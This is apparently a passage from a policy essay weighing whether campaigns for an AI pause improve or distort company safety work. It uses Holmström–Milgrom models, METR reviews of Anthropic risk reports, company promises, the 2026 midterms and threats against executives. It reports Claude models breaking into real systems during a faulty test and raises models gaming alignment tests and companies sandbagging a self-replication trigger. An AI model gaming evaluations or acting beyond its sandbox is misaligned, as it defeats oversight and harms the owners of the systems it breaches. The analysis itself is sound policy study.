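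Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigners would have to spend 30 to win it. They would gain 70 by campaigning, so they should settle for voluntary measures worth slightly more than 70. If organising costs only 10, companies have to offer measures worth just over 90. Managers may take an open letter that quickly collects thirty thousand signatures as a sign that organising has become cheap. Both sides can be better off because nobody pays for a fight, though the public gets a weaker measure than the law.

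Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea by using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. This is encouraging because the companies reduced pollution rather than merely promising to. But American factories have to report those releases to a public inventory, so anyone can check the amounts, and there is no comparable way to measure an AI model's alignment.

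Companies may also be able to weaken the threat of a pause with modest voluntary measures. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. Someone who opposes a pause might welcome this, but if a modest programme satisfies everybody, companies have no reason to offer a better one.

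Campaigners can also hurt a company without any help from a legislature. David Baron and Daniel Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007) models campaigners who make a demand, threaten some harm if the company refuses, and promise a reward, such as public praise, if it agrees. The company gives in if the harm and the lost reward together would be worse for it than complying. An AI company would refuse a demand to stop training better models, because it would lose most of its future business by agreeing and no boycott would do nearly as much damage. It may instead take precautions so that campaigners target another company, and for that it only has to look better than its rivals.

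Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. In their 2007 paper, they estimated that a protest lowered the company's share price by roughly 0.4 to 1 per cent on average, after allowing for movements in the market. For a company worth a trillion dollars, that would be $4 billion to $10 billion, enough for managers to notice. Protests did more damage when they concerned workers or consumers, and less when the press had already written a lot about the company, probably because investors then had other information to go on. The estimate is probably too high for a march about existential risk outside OpenAI's offices, because the march wouldn't be about workers or consumers and few companies get more coverage than OpenAI.

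Pressure also comes from the people a company wants to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general process a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

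Amodei has an interest in this story, because it justifies his company's existence, and he gives no figures. He also thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", so he isn't describing a response to the threat of one. The mechanism is still plausible, because good researchers are scarce, can choose where to work, and can usually tell whether a company has a serious research team or only a web page about responsibility. A call for a pause could add to this pressure by prompting more candidates to ask about safety, or weaken it by persuading the most worried ones to refuse to work at any AI company.

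### Safety work that looks good

In the 2023 forum debate, a participant who did alignment research at an AI company argued that public pressure would lead companies to do safety work that looked good to the public at the expense of work that was actually good. This is a case of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure rather than what it was meant to measure. The participant granted that if a campaign for a pause reached much of the public, governments, companies and researchers would all feel pressure to act and would get more done, and considered this a huge advantage.

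The author thought this was already happening a little, with companies choosing some of their public statements according to how people worried about existential risk would react. Those people at least follow the research. The general public matters much more to a company and has much less patience for detail, so trying to satisfy it would cause far worse distortion. At the extreme, companies would replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations departments, which would do the minimum the rules required and keep everybody reasonably happy.

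Alignment research would suffer most, because the best of it is technical, detailed and hard to explain. A paper on how to detect a model's hidden goals would get less attention than a promise that a chatbot will be polite to children. The author also believed that the best alignment research happens inside AI companies, so a campaign that distorted their priorities would damage the most important work. That harm alone was enough for the author to oppose public advocacy meant to create pressure for a pause, though with only moderate confidence. The author also worried about controversy and political deadlock, but had no objection to persuading policymakers, researchers and company staff directly, and thought it was working.

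Governments might make the same mistake. The author's examples from environmental policy were bans on plastic straws, the switch from plastic to paper bags, and opposition to nuclear power, all of which may please voters more than they help the environment. The author also gave a hypothetical example about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce highly rated ones. Researchers often criticise this method. If the public turned against it too, governments might regulate it so heavily that companies switched to letting AI systems improve themselves, which the author expected to be much more dangerous.

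The post's author wanted a conditional pause. One suggested trigger was a test of whether a model can copy itself and survive on its own, with a halt once it could do, say, 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability. Such a rule gives companies an incentive to make their models do badly on the test. The author admitted that it would be easier to game than a blanket ban but didn't expect the leading companies to try, at least in the short term, because they cared somewhat about safety. This is in some tension with the expectation that companies would neglect research the public never hears about, since companies that care enough not to cheat on a test may also care enough to keep funding that research. The two expectations could both be right, because a company can neglect obscure research without intending to deceive anyone, simply by giving its managers other things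 to do.

### A company with two tasks

The economics behind this objection comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who asked in 1991 how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which are harder to measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when two tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can measure only one, the best bonus for the measured task may be small or even zero. A teacher on a fixed salary who likes teaching will spend some time on both the tested material and the skills that are harder to measure.

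In the same way, an AI company can do visible safety work (x), such as publishing reports, and hidden safety work (y), such as obscure alignment research. Suppose that it chooses both amounts to maximise

r·x + (9x − x²/2) + (9y − y²/2) − (x + y)²/2.

Here r is the reward outsiders give for each unit of visible work, in good publicity or a lower risk of harsh laws. The two brackets are what the company gains from each kind of work for its own reasons, such as avoiding accidents. The last term is the cost, which depends on the total because both kinds of work need the same scarce people. The company does best where 2x + y = 9 + r and x + 2y = 9. Raising r by 3 therefore adds two units of visible work and removes one unit of hidden work.

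The last two columns show the total safety value, counting each unit of visible work as worth 1 to the world.

| Reward (r) | Visible work | Hidden work | Safety if a hidden unit is worth 4 | Safety if a hidden unit is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

As the reward rises from 0 to 9, the company does 50 per cent more safety work, and an outsider who saw only the visible part would think it had tripled its efforts. But if hidden work is worth four times as much as visible work, the total benefit to the world falls by 40 per cent. In this example, pressure does harm whenever a unit of hidden work is worth more than two units of visible work.

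The result holds only if the two kinds of work compete for the same people. If a company can hire lawyers and report writers from a separate budget, it can do more visible work without doing less alignment research. Holmström and Milgrom recommended this kind of separation, giving easily measured tasks to one employee and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A company that added a compliance department alongside its safety team would be following their advice. The concern in the 2023 post was that the compliance department would replace the safety team.

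The objection also matters less for a careless company. If a company would do no hidden safety work anyway, pressure can't reduce it, and any visible work the company adds is a gain. So the danger is greatest when campaigners target the most careful companies. The post welcomed a protest outside Meta because earlier protests had singled out the companies that took safety most seriously.

Some outsiders, such as recruits or expert inspectors, can see the hidden work. Suppose they reward it as strongly as the public rewards visible work, at 3 points a unit. The company then does four units of each, and if hidden work is worth 4, total safety rises from 15 to 20. Much of the case for pressure therefore depends on giving informed people enough access to judge the hidden work.

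### Letting outsiders check

One way to push companies to be safer, and not just look safer, is to demand only what outsiders can verify. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies signed commitments on testing and transparency. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it didn't publish a safety document for the model until some weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, and in August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, released by PauseAI's British branch, that accused Google of breaking its commitments. Anybody could check whether the document existed on the day of release. PauseAI wants a pause, but this demand was much smaller, and a company could meet it quickly if it had already done the tests.

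The most important questions are harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. A campaign that demanded better alignment scores might get them without getting better-aligned models, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence behind their judgments first, because auditors can do little with a claim that is too vague to be proved false.

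Another way is to put independent evaluators inside the companies. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and asked other companies to do the same. In October the company gave this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, they also got company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

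An outside check had already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In several tests of hacking ability, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet and they broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It found a fourth in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious. The public would not have known that the first search had missed some transcripts, so the wider search is hard to dismiss as work for show.

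In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would have to refuse the audit. METR also has too few people for the job, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent have legal authority.

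Gyges is right about the authority, since no law would stop Anthropic from throwing METR out. But Anthropic would have to do so in public, shortly after promising the opposite, and the researchers it wants to hire would notice. The arrangement therefore depends on outside pressure, which is a point in favour of pressure from people who understand what evaluators do.

A third reply to the objection is that companies don't focus on obscure alignment research without public pressure either. Investors and customers reward capable models more reliably than campaigners reward safety, and these commercial rewards also draw staff away from hidden work. If public pressure moves staff from product development to visible safety work, the world gains even if that work is second-rate, but it loses if the staff come from the alignment team. Nobody outside the companies has good figures on which of these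 happens, and Holmström and Milgrom's model can't supply them.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders see the most, so it provides the best evidence on how real a company's safety measures are. This openness also makes it a poor guide to the rest of the industry. But if its measures turn out to be weaker than they look, there is little reason to expect better from companies that show less.

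In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's next report, which was 186 pages long, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed that a filter meant to catch dangerous requests about chemistry and biology had had a gap for eleven months without anyone noticing.

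A company that cared only about its image would have left out some of these disclosures, which gave Anthropic's critics new grounds for complaint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, went through the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and found a good deal more to worry about. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring.

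But the report still made things look better than they were. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

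This was a fairly light review, written before METR got its new access and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The finding about monitoring is what we would expect if the Goodhart objection were right, since a safety measure looked better from outside the company than from inside. But it doesn't show that public pressure caused the difference. Companies had reasons to exaggerate their precautions long before there were any protest marches, and without a demand for risk reports, METR would have had no claim to examine.

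A second gap concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was technically accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two, which was what readers most needed to know.

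METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. METR may not have caused that announcement, but its published review would have made it awkward for Anthropic to stay silent.

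Even evaluators with this much access can't show the public everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shares the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This may well be true, and people who worry about a race should want such information kept secret. But without that evidence, the public has to trust METR, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

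Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of whether AI agents used inside the companies could go rogue. Scorecards cover more companies, but in less depth. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had experts grade seven developers on safety. Anthropic got the highest mark, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, and none got above a D for its plans to control superhuman AI. The institute is not a neutral judge, because it organised the 2023 letter. Its index also relies heavily on what companies publish, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more without becoming safer. The poor marks for planning are more informative, because a company with a good plan could easily have published it.

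### Promises kept and promises dropped

Companies have kept some of their promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as its policy required, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. It also began working with embedded evaluators about a month after Amodei said it would.

Other promises did not last. The 2023 post cited OpenAI's Superalignment project as a sign that the company cared about safety. OpenAI had promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. In April 2025 the company revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In 2026, during a campaign for pauses, Anthropic dropped its own promise of a conditional pause, a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally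 if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an argument about this record between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living. Calvin's complaints included the dropped commitment, a new, weaker set of rules that placed no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that the policy changes gave the company flexibility it needed, and that some of the other items were mistakes. He then listed things that had cost Anthropic money: supporting a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular, delaying a model, putting aggressive biological safeguards on others and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

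Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had made sacrifices in taking these steps, though other considerations had forced it to take several of them. The two lists are mostly compatible. Nearly everything on Amodei's is a sacrifice the company has already made, while the commitment it dropped concerned one it might have to make later. OpenAI's broken promise was also mostly about the future, since the company was to provide the computing power over four years. Such promises require little of a company when it makes them, and they may calm the public as well as real measures do. A campaign that accepts them as concessions will probably get more of them, and companies have found them the easiest concessions to take back.

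## Does calling for a pause turn companies and politicians against concern about existential risk?

A company that drops a promise may still want outsiders to think it cares about safety. Calls for a pause would do more damage if they turned companies and politicians against concern about existential risk altogether. The size of this effect matters. In the invented example used earlier, a call was worthwhile if it made a backlash five percentage points more likely, but not if it made one ten points more likely.

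People who expect a backlash think companies may organise politically to protect their business, or may stop consulting anyone they associate with calls for a pause. They also think existential risk may become one party's issue, which would stall legislation, and that researchers who care about safety may leave the field, or never enter it, because they dislike the campaigners.

### Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024

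The best-known accusation of this kind comes from Amodei (2026), the head of an AI company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He thought they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". In his view, this made a backlash inevitable. The issue became culturally polarised, progress on it stalled, and by 2025 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, even though the danger was much closer. Amodei wants people to campaign for limited rules while they find out whether the evidence supports stronger ones. He thinks there is a decent chance that the world will eventually need much stronger action.

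Amodei doesn't specify in the passage which extreme actions he meant. He could have meant a pause, or Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, made a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He complains about tone as much as about demands, so a dry letter signed by Yoshua Bengio may not have done the damage he describes, even if other people's posts did.

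His account relies on the political mood having changed after the loud calls for a pause. But the companies didn't turn against the subject immediately. Two months after the 2023 letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Much also happened between the letter and the change in mood that had little to do with a pause. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement, though the dispute wasn't about a pause. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Meanwhile, AI companies became some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

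The loudest opponents of concern about existential risk also don't seem to have been reacting mainly to calls for a pause. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, began in 2022, before the letter calling for a pause. In October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that listed "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy and argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Calls for a pause surely gave him something to write against, but his list also included sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety, whose supporters had mostly never asked anyone to stop training models.

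### How hard companies fight milder demands

If calls for a pause provoke companies in a way that other demands don't, companies should resist modest rules much less. We would also expect this if campaigners could succeed by copying the opponents of new housing, who ask for reasonable conditions and never for a halt.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that contained no pause, provided a test. Under the bill, proposed by state senator Scott Wiener, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the state could have sued them if a model caused one. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment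 firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which mainly makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. So softer demands get further, as the housing comparison predicts. But the industry fought hard against a bill that most campaigners for a pause considered far too weak.

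It went on to spend money against the politicians behind such bills. In 2025 Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring large developers to write safety plans. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such spending aims to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who push them.

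Companies and officials also attacked people with modest demands in these years. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several of its critics, including Encode, a small group that had supported SB 53 and opposed the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was backing these critics. That autumn, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

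| Hostile act | What the target had asked for | Was it a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry campaign against SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, audits and liability for the largest models | No |
| OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode (2025) | A transparency law, and a stop to OpenAI's restructuring | No |
| Sacks's attack on Anthropic (2025) | Transparency rules | No |
| Leading the Future's campaign against Bores (from 2025) | Safety plans from large developers | No |
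| Senators' attacks on a bill to halt data centre construction (2026) | A moratorium on new data centres | Close to one |

These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, but they suggest that a group can make enemies without demanding a pause. Part of the reason may be that a pause was never close to becoming law. Suppose a set of safety rules would cost a company $1 billion and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, while a pause would cost it $50 billion and has a 1 per cent chance. The expected cost is $500 million either way, so the company has as much reason to fight the rules as the pause. If it fought both equally hard, that would not show that its managers dislike them equally.

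A defender of the backlash argument could also answer that the calls for a pause had already made companies suspicious, so they saw SB 1047 as a first step towards a halt. Some opponents did describe the bill as the work of doomsayers. Nobody can rule this out, because we can't observe how companies would have reacted to the bill if the letter had never appeared. The closest comparison is the cryptocurrency industry, which faced no campaign about human extinction. Its fund, Fairshake, spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections to get friendlier regulation, and Leading the Future copied the method. Rich industries that expect regulation buy political influence, and the AI industry would very probably have done so even if everybody had asked only for safety plans.

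Nor did all the companies react in the same way. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, describe the spending on the 2026 midterm elections as a result of political divisions within the industry. By early November AI-focused funds had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. Opponents of regulation accounted for $27.9 million of this and supporters for $44.4 million. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to the non-profit behind Public First, the main network on the safety side. (Some of the supporters' money came from unions and Democratic donors who care more about who controls AI than about extinction.)

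There is plenty of evidence that companies organise against regulation, but very little that they do so because of calls for a pause. Those calls may have added to the hostility, since a threat to stop a company's main business gives its investors a strong reason to donate. But SB 1047 and the campaign against Bores suggest that the added hostility was small compared with what milder rules provoked on their own.

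### Controversy and deadlock

The researcher who warned in 2023 that companies would do safety work for show also warned that a public campaign could keep legislatures from acting. Campaigns that reach a large part of the public nearly always become controversial, the researcher argued, because most issues that move millions of people divide them. A government may then fail to act where it would have acted if the issue had stayed obscure. This last claim draws on the "Secret Congress" theory, which holds that American legislators of both parties agree more often when voters aren't watching, since neither side gains anything by picking a fight. The researcher thought both harms might be very large but was unsure about their size.

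One advocate of public campaigning argued the opposite in the same debate, saying that if voters care about AI, politicians have more power against the industry's lobbyists and less need to compromise with them. The two arguments probably apply to different situations. Quiet agreement works well for a rule that no rich industry opposes. But when lobbyists are already at work, as they were in California, keeping the issue quiet leaves legislators without public support against them.

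Calls for a pause may also put off moderate politicians because of who takes them up. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the American left, introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. The bill would not pause training directly, but it would have much the same effect over time. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator on the populist right, had expressed sympathy with its concerns. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht called the bill bad policy and worse politics, even for someone who cares only about catastrophic risk. Leicht argued that an alliance of the left and right fringes looks bipartisan but repels the moderates who decide what passes, and that condemning a pause becomes the easiest way for moderates to show that their own AI proposals aren't hostile to growth. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected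 the bill within hours, and the insults included "idiocy" and "China First".

Leicht also expected that safety advocates would lose control of their demand for a pause. Unions, environmental groups and people who dislike large technology companies have more voters behind them than existential risk does. When an alliance with these groups had to compromise, it would keep the parts that hurt the companies and drop the treaty that a safe pause depends on. The result would be the badly enforced national pause that Nora Belrose feared, and Leicht gives a plausible account of how politics could produce it.

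The insults are evidence of hostility to something close to a pause. But they don't show that the issue had become partisan, because they came from Democrats, and Ocasio-Cortez is a Democrat while Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the party. In 2024, too, some leading opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats, including Newsom and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. And senators who call a moratorium idiotic may still vote for safety tests.

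Public opinion has split less sharply along party lines than Amodei's account would suggest. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

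A gap of 22 points is not small, and a single poll can't show whether it has grown since 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, which is the reason Trump gives for refusing to slow AI down. Even so, most voters in both parties lean the same way, so the issue is not yet polarised in the way that abortion or gun control is. A pause was not a fringe idea in the 2023 debate. The survey that asked about it directly found 51 per cent of the public in favour and 25 per cent against. The milder demand for regulation modelled on the agency that approves medicines was more popular, as the housing comparison implies, with 70 per cent for and 21 per cent against.

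Politicians show a similar pattern. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1, for an AI sceptic, to 5, for an AI booster. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security and jobs. They were far apart only on data centres, which people associate with higher electricity bills. Republicans averaged 3.64 on that topic and Democrats 1.97. If calls for a pause had made existential risk a partisan subject, the parties should have been far apart on safety.

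The split over data centres could still spread to the rest of AI policy. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Some candidates called for pauses on data centres and some warned of AI's dangers, though most talked about the cost of living and corruption. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and welcomes Democrats taking up the cause, but the association with Democrats could be a problem for Republicans who want safety tests.

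### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the industry's funds did badly. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

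These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the theory that demanding too much had turned the country against concern about AI. The four Democrats on Gage's list of Public First's candidates all won, while four of the five Republicans lost. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were also Republicans. Democrats flipped more than forty House seats that year, and one could predict nearly all of these results from the candidates' parties alone. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were AI boosters, but that means little unless we know how many of the winning Republicans were boosters too.

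Polls differ on how much voters cared about AI. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found AI at the bottom of the list of issues, driving 1 per cent of votes. The exit poll probably let people name many major factors, while Buchanan's poll made them choose one. But Buchanan also found that voters put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

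The elections may matter more for what politicians conclude from them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but argues that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's money. Hashim expects a law in 2027 with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and thinks even a moratorium on data centres may be possible. Trump would still have to sign any such law, and Hashim made the forecast the morning after an election, when forecasts tend to be bold. Still, it is the opposite of what the deadlock argument predicts, since strong legislation had become more likely even though AI was more prominent and controversial than ever.

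Amodei's remark that the pendulum had swung towards AI's opportunities was fair when he made it in January. By the autumn, most voters wanted slower progress, and so did Amodei. If the calls for a pause in 2023 and 2024 did cause a backlash, it was over within about three years. That could still have done serious harm if those were the years that mattered most, but it is evidence against the idea that a premature demand permanently turns people against an issue.

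The change of mood doesn't vindicate the campaigners either. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), the anger that helped Democrats was about data centres. People who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill may have no opinion about extinction, and they may lose interest if the company offers to pay the bill.

### Who gets consulted, and who joins

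The fear that companies will shut out people associated with a pause has the least evidence behind it. Governments did not shut out Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter. A few months later, Britain chose him to lead an international scientific report on AI safety on behalf of some thirty countries. Companies have more freedom to choose whom they listen to, and an evaluator who wants access to a company has a reason not to demand that it stop work. But the advocate of public campaigning argued that pressure should help evaluators get access, because a company that faces an angry public needs somebody independent to vouch for it and might end up begging evaluators to come in. Anthropic gave METR's staff nearly the same access as employees in a year of protests and petitions, which is at least consistent with this argument.

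The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. During the 2023 debate, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity described two possible futures for people who work on AI safety. In one, they know more than anyone else about the latest models. Young researchers come to them for the interesting conversations, and when the public demands regulation, there are enough competent people to staff the new agencies. In the other, AI safety becomes more like the environmental movement, reaching more people but repelling many of the most able ones. Members exaggerate the dangers of existing models to win support and come to oppose useful alignment research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The resulting laws are full of loopholes because the movement cares more about making a statement than about details.

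The researcher admitted to caricature. They supported some public campaigning and wanted AI to develop more slowly, but thought that campaigns for a pause risked pushing the field towards the second future. The evidence was a couple of anecdotes. Someone had called a friend who worked in machine learning "worse than Hitler", and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem.

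One person replied by reversing the two stories. In this version, the knowledgeable community might make steady progress on its favourite topics, draw more talented people into building AI, and run out of time. The movement that resembles environmentalism might win major laws and hundreds of billions of dollars, as climate campaigners did for clean energy. The researcher answered that money does less for alignment than for solar panels, because there are no agreed measures of success and the goal keeps changing, so it would be a mistake to trade a culture of understanding for one of activism. Another participant shared the researcher's worry but pointed out that the bad habits of environmentalism took at least five years to develop, and that advanced AI might arrive before similar habits could form.

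More than three years later, people inside the companies don't seem to regard slowing down as a cause for outsiders who know nothing about the technology. Staff at four of the largest AI companies signed the July 2026 petition for a slowdown, which is evidence against the idea that the cause drives away technical people. But the signatures don't show how many students chose another subject after seeing the protests, and nobody has counted those students. The warning about recruitment and the replies to it therefore both rest on plausible stories and a few anecdotes.

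### Threats and violence

One of the harms Bostrom listed was that some campaigners might turn to extremism. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby undetected and told a guard that one of the company's leaders was going to be killed. Police also responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

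It would be unfair to blame this on open letters without more evidence. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the accused man's mental health emerged at a hearing in July. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police were still looking for a possible accomplice. The threats at Anthropic came from people with quite different grievances. One man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children over something he accused the company of stealing. People also had reasons to be angry about AI that didn't come from campaigners. In the discussion that Mills describes, the law professor Nathaniel Persily said that AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had added to the public's anxiety.

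An earlier case did involve a campaign group. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by a former member of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence and had warned the police and the companies. It responded as one would hope, but the case shows that a peaceful movement can't fully control who joins it or what they do after they leave.

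Violence could produce a backlash even if calls for a pause had nothing to do with it, because companies and the public may not distinguish petitioners from arsonists. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reported in September that Anthropic was working on a way to monitor its opponents. Ellis and colleagues found that executives were reconsidering both how they protect themselves and how they talk about their products. If some executives decide it is safer not to mention extinction risk in public, the threats will have made that risk harder to discuss.

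## Does a demand for a pause help or hurt people asking for milder rules?

Most people who worry about existential risk ask for safety tests, published risk reports or licences for the largest models rather than marching for a pause, and many of them are nervous about the people who do march. If protesters block the door of an AI company, a senator's adviser may be less willing to meet someone from a think tank who wants an auditing law, or may be relieved that the person wants only that.

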